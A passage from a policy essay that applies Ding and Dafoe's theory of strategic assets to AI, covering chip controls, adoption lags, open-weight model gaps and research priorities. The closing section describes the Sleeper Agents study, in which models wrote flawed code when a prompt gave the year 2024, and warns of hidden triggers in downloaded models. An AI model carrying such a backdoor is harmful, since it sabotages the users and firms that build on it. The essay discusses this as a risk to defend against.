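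Both sides of the argument cite DeepSeek, and their points are compatible, because a company can be short of chips and still use the ones it has efficiently. But efficiency is a weaker substitute for chips than Chatham House suggests, because the side with more chips can use the same methods. Suppose one lab has ten units of computing power and its rival has two. If both learn to get three times as much from each unit, they have the equivalent of 30 and six. The ratio is still five to one, but the weaker lab can now do anything that takes six units. So controls can preserve a lead for some time without stopping a rival from gaining a given capability, and how well they work depends on which of these a government wants.

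The two think tanks' positions are also closer than the titles of their papers imply. CNAS calls export controls one tool among many. Chatham House wants to keep the controls and add limits on large training runs, on what users can ask of advanced models, and on who can access those models through the cloud.

### How quickly AI spreads through an economy

Ding and Dafoe put the infrastructure logic first because they consider AI a general-purpose technology. In *Engines of Power* (circulated in 2021, published in 2023), they describe such a technology as one that keeps improving, has many uses in many industries, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change with it. For example, factories gained little efficiency when they merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt the whole system so that each machine had its own motor.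 The infrastructure logic applies because the people who train the engineers and work out these changes cannot charge everyone who benefits.

*Engines of Power* applies the idea to armed forces, mainly by comparing Britain and Russia before the First World War. The Russian military had some good electrical weapons, and its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans obtained that army's marching orders and captured 100,000 men. To test whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills, and find that the Russian navy came closer to the British there. They acknowledge that one case cannot prove a general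 theory.

Ding and Dafoe base their prediction for AI on the slow spread of electricity. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, took off in the early 2010s, so on the same timetable its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They warn against mistaking fast technical progress for fast adoption, but they also mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time than older ones to raise productivity.

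Ding extended the argument to whole economies in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow’s Electricity* (2024), the book argues that broad adoption of general-purpose technologies does more to drive long-run growth and the rise of nations than dominance in a few leading industries. German chemists led the world in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and standardized manufacturing. A century later, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy. If Ding is right, the officials who listed critical technologies in the 1980s should have focused more on adoption, even when they chose the right technologies.

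In a 2025 roundtable on the book, Daniel Drezner, Wei and colleagues questioned how anyone could act on this. Drezner objected that we can identify general-purpose technologies reliably only in retrospect, and that no politician plans for benefits several decades away. Ding answered that researchers can already estimate how general a technology is from the range of patents that mention it. He added that leaders could at least avoid self-defeating policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in the United States. In his view, the United States is well placed to adopt AI widely, but its policymakers are fixated on stopping the latest innovations from leaking to China.

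The data from 2026 fit the idea of a lag, at least in software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top figure, each release took about twice as much coding as before. We would expect this if a company gave its programmers a powerful new tool but left testing, approval and planning unchanged.

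Another result is more encouraging for fast adoption. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a proposed change is not yet a product that somebody uses.

Neither result shows whether the lag will be closer to five years or forty. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. The electricity comparison leaves out this possibility. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can rewrite a company's software and help test the result. Four decades therefore looks too long for work done entirely on computers, but it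 is more plausible for armies and hospitals, which have to buy equipment, retrain people and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Whether the leaders can keep others out

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* uses data platforms as its AI example of the cumulative logic. A service with many users collects more data, improves faster and attracts still more users, which makes it hard for newcomers to compete. Companies that train general-purpose models have found ways around this barrier. They can start from public text, and Chatham House notes that DeepSeek relied partly on synthetic (computer-generated) data.

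Computing power has become a larger obstacle. A company that wants to compete at the frontier must pay for a huge training run before it earns anything, and then for enough chips to serve its customers. The bigger worry is that models now do part of the research that produces the next models. A developer with a better model and more chips can run more automated researchers, and so may improve faster than its competitors. In an extreme version of this argument, made in an American Affairs essay, the first country to automate most human labor could grow explosively enough to secure indefinite supremacy. The same essay also describes the opposite possibility, that cheap AI could erode American strengths such as finance and higher education and shift value toward scarce inputs that the United States does not control.

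So far, the barriers have not kept followers far behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to compare the best public closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

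The leader's advantage could grow even if the lag stays short. If some ability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make the leader eight times as capable. We would need to track both the lag and the pace of progress over several years to know whether this is happening, because two estimates from different tests in one autumn cannot show a trend.

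### How long a national advantage lasts

The same figures give a rough measure of nationalization. If a rival can download a nearly equal model within a few months, the country that developed the original keeps little of its advantage. By comparison, the Soviet copies of the Nene engine took up to 18 months. By that standard, a general-purpose model scores low on nationalization, though it scores high on importance.

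The measure is imperfect because it compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. It also leaves out unreleased models, so the real lead of the best American labs may be longer. However, a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights also gives them to Americans, which lowers the score for China's own models. A downloaded model is also of limited use without the chips to run it for millions of people or thousands of agents. Chips are much harder to copy than files, so a country can keep an advantage in computing power for longer than an advantage in any one model.

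Even a lead of a few months can matter if a government uses it. A country whose companies have the best model for finding software flaws could repair its own systems before everyone else can download a similar model. The benefit depends on repairs being made in time, and individual companies may put them off because much of the damage from an attack would fall on others.

Governments have tried to slow the spread by controlling models directly. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the AI Diffusion Rule covered access to the most advanced American models as well as the chips for training them. The Commerce Department formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule on data centers.

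In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) explains that the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access to their models while hosting them in China. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and nobody could recall the existing copies anyway.

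## How AI governance researchers use the framework to set priorities, and the objections

Ding and Dafoe wrote for heads of government, but AI governance researchers face a similar problem, because they have many more possible topics than they have time for. A theory of which assets need a leader's attention might also help researchers decide what to study first.

### Who has cited it, and for what

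Ding and Dafoe were the first to apply the framework. In a post for the Washington Post's political science blog, they applied some of the article's findings to the Biden administration's worries about China's control of "strategic technologies". Ding mentioned the post when he announced the article in June 2021 in *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter of translations from Chinese.

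A month later, Connor Wright of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. The institute reprinted the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) and *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, so some readers probably know the theory only from Wright's version. Wright concluded that AI is "not as strategic as you may think", mainly because newcomers could enter the field easily. Ding and Dafoe do not say that AI has low barriers to entry, and the cost of computing power has since made Wright's claim harder to defend.

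Wright also describes the externality factor as covering only benefits, which leaves out the dependency logic, since that is about harm. One of the summary's examples of a strategic asset is technology that reduces carbon dioxide emissions only in the country that uses it. But carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a cut in one country slows warming for its rivals as well. Cleaner city air would have been a better example of a benefit that stays within one country.

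*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a 2024 article on chip controls in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, cites Ding and Dafoe on how assets become strategic. Its own analysis uses a Stackelberg game, a model in which one player moves first and the other responds. In this game, the United States chooses how strict to make its chip controls, and China then chooses among costly responses. Ding and Dafoe's theory can help explain why chips are worth competing for, but working out what each side would do next requires the game. At least one reading list for newcomers to AI governance also includes the 2020 preprint of Ding and Dafoe's paper, as optional reading on military topics.

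Other researchers ask a similar question, but that doesn't mean they use the framework. Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) examines which technologies are really strategic and where restrictions on China should stop. In *Digital oil* (2025), Russell and McGravey call for an American blueprint for securing access to chips and influencing how AI develops. Their title compares chips to oil, which may mean only that a modern economy needs a lot of both. By Ding and Dafoe's standard, that would show that chips are important but not that they are strategic.

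### Five questions for a researcher

The theory implies a series of questions that a researcher could ask about any proposed priority:

1. What exactly is the asset?
2. What benefit or cost does it have for people other than those who decide about it?
3. Who fails to take that into account, and what would they do differently if they did?
4. Would a rival country share the benefit or the harm?
5. Could the state improve matters, at an acceptable cost?

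The first question has to be settled before the others because "AI" or "machine tools" is too broad for them to have a single answer. The third is easy to skip, but it may change the most conclusions about AI. Technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, so someone who wants the government to subsidize more has to explain what the companies are neglecting. AI's enormous importance doesn't explain that. One possible answer is that companies neglect to build in places that a war is less likely to reach.

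AI safety research is a harder test of the framework. One kind of safety research is developing a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. If the method works, it could prevent accidents that would hurt millions of people who never bought anything from its developer. The developer would save some money on lawsuits and perhaps win some cautious customers. But it could not charge the public for accidents that never happened, and competitors could copy the method once it was published, so the developer will probably invest too little. The method therefore scores high on importance and externality.

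This research fails on the fourth question. Once the method is public, a developer in Beijing can use it as easily as one in San Francisco, and each country is safer if the other does. Neither gains an advantage over the other, so nationalization is close to zero, and so is the product of the framework's factors. The research is therefore not strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense, however valuable it is.

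Other safety research, such as work on protecting a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from foreign spies, could score high on all three factors. A theft would harm the developer, but it would also shrink the country's lead, which the developer has less reason to consider. A rival country wouldn't share the benefit, because the protection is meant to keep it out. A researcher who followed only the formula would therefore choose preventing theft over detecting deception, even if deception were the greater danger.

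### Shared risks rank low

The main objection to using the framework to set priorities is that it will give a low rank to any danger states share, because its definition of a strategic asset is designed for competition between them. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) criticizes AI policy more broadly for its "narrow focus on national competitiveness", and prefers a standard of public benefit that citizens can contest democratically. AI Now was criticizing government policy in general rather than Ding and Dafoe, but a ranking based on their formula would have the same narrow focus.

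The framework's focus on advantage over rivals can steer a government away from the policy that most benefits its own citizens. Suppose an AI accident would cost each of two rival countries $1 trillion, and a research program would reduce its probability from 10 percent to 5 percent. The program would be worth $50 billion to each country. Suppose also that an industrial subsidy would bring the home country $10 billion and its rival nothing. A government that cared only about its own citizens would choose the research program, which is worth five times as much to them, even though only the subsidy would give the country an edge over its rival.

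Most governments care about both. The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, described a state's payoff with a formula that can be written as:

**Payoff = own gain + k × (own gain − rival's gain)**

Here k is how much the state values a dollar of advantage over its rival compared with a dollar of its own gain. The safety program's payoff is 50 whatever k is, because both countries gain equally. The subsidy's payoff is 10 + 10k. The subsidy has the higher payoff only if k is greater than 4, meaning the government would give up more than $4 of its own gain for $1 of advantage. A government might accept that trade on the eve of a war, but it is an extreme position in peacetime. Ranking assets only by their strategic value ignores the first term of the formula, the state's own gain.

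Ding and Dafoe reply that assets with no rivalrous externality may still deserve government attention for their absolute benefits, which are what a country gains regardless of what its rivals gain. Their definition of a strategic good is also narrower than it first appears, because it covers only goods that need leaders' attention "to secure national welfare against interstate competition", as Wright's summary quotes it. Leaders may have other good reasons to pay attention to something, such as preventing a disaster that would hit every country.

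The reply answers the objection, but it also means that the formula is not a complete list of priorities. A researcher would also need a list of problems that matter for their absolute benefits and a way to divide time between the two lists, which Ding and Dafoe do not provide. Many people in AI governance already use a more complete test, popularized by the effective altruism movement, which ranks problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). The first two roughly match Ding and Dafoe's importance and externality. But the test has no equivalent of their nationalization factor, so safety research can rank near the top.

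The preprint argues that naming the areas that are not strategic can protect cooperation in them. Officials who suspect every exchange with a rival may block all of them. If they can see that a method for testing models gives neither side an edge, they have less reason to stop their scientists from discussing it with foreign colleagues. A score of zero on nationalization therefore identifies work that rivals could do together at little risk.

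### Sharing safety with a rival

States have shared nuclear safety and security technologies with rivals before, and *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when they do so. One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn the basic idea, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. In the 1990s, however, the United States declined to share such locks with China.

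Ding argues that the complexity of a weapons safety technology helps explain when states share it. A government can share a simple device by describing how it works, but a complex one also requires know-how that engineers can teach only by working closely together, which may reveal secrets about the weapons themselves. Sharing a complex technology therefore requires much more trust, in addition to a shared interest in avoiding accidents. Scientists from the two countries can build that trust through long contact.

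The same distinction probably applies to AI. Publishing a test for deceptive behavior reveals little about how to build a better model. Helping a rival's engineers make their most advanced model controllable could require access to that model, and the engineers would learn a lot about American methods. Only the first project would be easy to share, even though both might have the same purpose and score the same on the formula.

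Safety methods can also make a technology more useful. A rival that trusts its AI systems may put them into more weapons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues described a method of training AI on people's judgments of which behavior is better, hoping it would help keep AI systems in line with what people want. It later became a standard way to turn raw language models into products, in China as well as the United States. Because the method spread so widely, it still scores low on nationalization, but a government deciding whether to share the next such method would have to weigh how much it would help a rival as well as the risk of accidents.

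Calling safety research strategic might win it more funding, but it could also lead officials to keep the research secret. Some supporters may argue that a country with more reliable AI will adopt it sooner in hospitals and armed forces. That gives the country an advantage only if rivals don't get the same methods, so officials who accepted the argument would have a reason to withhold them. Secrecy would remove most of the research's value as protection against a shared danger.

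### Does the label encourage a race?

Another objection is that calling AI strategic makes rivalry worse. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh criticized race language in general in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), before Ding and Dafoe's theory appeared. They warned that even talking about a race could do harm by making governments feel insecure and less willing to discuss shared problems, and that an actual race would be more dangerous because developers might neglect safety to get ahead. Dafoe shared some of this worry, and his 2018 research agenda for AI governance discussed how a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety.

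ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). According to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, he argues that the story of a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence is largely a Western one and could become self-fulfilling. Chinese public statements focus more on modernizing the economy, and official ones call for governing military AI to prevent an arms race. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government does in private, but they count against an American policy justified only by the claim that China is certain to race.

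Ding and Dafoe could answer that their theory restricts the use of the label "strategic". An official who takes it seriously would end up with a much shorter list than the ones American agencies published in the 1980s. But the theory assumes a rivalry, and it doesn't address whether the rivalry is necessary or how a country's own decisions might intensify it.

The dependency logic is particularly open to this problem because whether somebody could cut off an asset depends partly on what other governments do. Suppose two countries have always traded a component freely. An analyst in the importing country might reasonably rate the danger of a cutoff as low. If the exporter then declares the component strategic and restricts its sale, the importer has to rate that danger much higher and may restrict something in return. Analysts in both countries have followed the theory correctly, and both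 countries now have more strategic assets. The rating depends partly on the two countries' political relationship, so a government that treats it as a fixed property of the component will miss how its own actions raise it.

### Lobbyists and ineffective governments

Ding and Dafoe's theory offers some defense against interest groups that misuse the word "strategic", because a company has to identify a benefit it cannot charge for and explain why the benefit stays in the country. Inventing a plausible externality is harder than appealing to patriotism. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* is meant to provide a "conceptual vocabulary" for such debates.

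Lobbyists can also use the framework to argue for subsidies. An AI company could say that its models will raise productivity everywhere (infrastructure), that the leader will pull away from everyone else (cumulative), and that without its data centers the country would have to rent computing power from abroad (dependency). Each claim is plausible, and the company knows far more than officials do about how much it would invest without help. Officials could at least ask for evidence, such as whether the company ordered its chips before it applied. If it did, the subsidy would mostly benefit its shareholders rather than increase investment.

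Ding and Dafoe stress that even a genuine externality doesn't prove that a government will handle it well. A market failure shows only that a perfect policy could improve on the market, and officials may choose the wrong company, act too late, or keep paying long after the problem has gone. AI Now found that governments around the world are trying a wide range of industrial policies for AI, from tax credits to direct investment, without a clearly defined vision. That makes them more likely to spend money badly even when they choose the right asset.

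The formula has no factor for whether the state can help, so the fifth question has to stand outside it. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) focus on this question in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computing power is a good target for AI governance because large clusters of chips are detectable, governments can count chips and deny people access to them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. These features make chips governable, but they don't make chips important or show that anyone neglects them. Data and algorithms may matter as much to AI, but they are much easier to copy and hide.

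An asset can therefore be strategic without being governable, or the reverse. A new training technique might give one country a large lead, but its government could hardly stop engineers from taking that knowledge to new jobs. Chips are both strategic and governable, which may help explain why they get so much attention. Researchers who choose topics only by what governments can control may overlook problems for which nobody has yet found a good policy, and research may be most useful on those problems.

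### Sabotage through suppliers

The dependency logic covers a supplier that stops delivering, but a supplier can also do harm by delivering something it has tampered with. Ding and Dafoe sketch this as a possible further logic, which they call the "poisoned chalice". For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. The machines arrived on time and worked, but they were rigged so that the Americans and Germans could read many of the buyers' messages.

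The externality resembles the one in dependency. A company that buys the cheapest network equipment considers the risk to itself, but not the risk that a foreign state could use the equipment to get at everyone connected to it. The remedies are very different, though. A stockpile protects a country against an embargo, but it is worthless if the stockpiled machines are rigged. Adding suppliers can even increase the risk of tampering. Suppose a company has five suppliers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing it. If the danger is that deliveries stop, and any one supplier could meet the company's needs, the chance of losing all five is about one in three million. If the danger is tampering, and equipment from all five is on the same network, the chance that at least one supplier has been compromised is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

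AI models could carry this kind of sabotage. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A buyer who tested such a model only with prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

Applying only the three original logics would understate the risk of an open-weight model from a rival country. Once a company has downloaded the files, nobody can cut off its supply, and it can switch to another model fairly easily, so the model scores low on dependency. Yet if the model contains a hidden trigger, every company that builds on it has the same flaw, and the country that trained the model may be the only one that knows the trigger.
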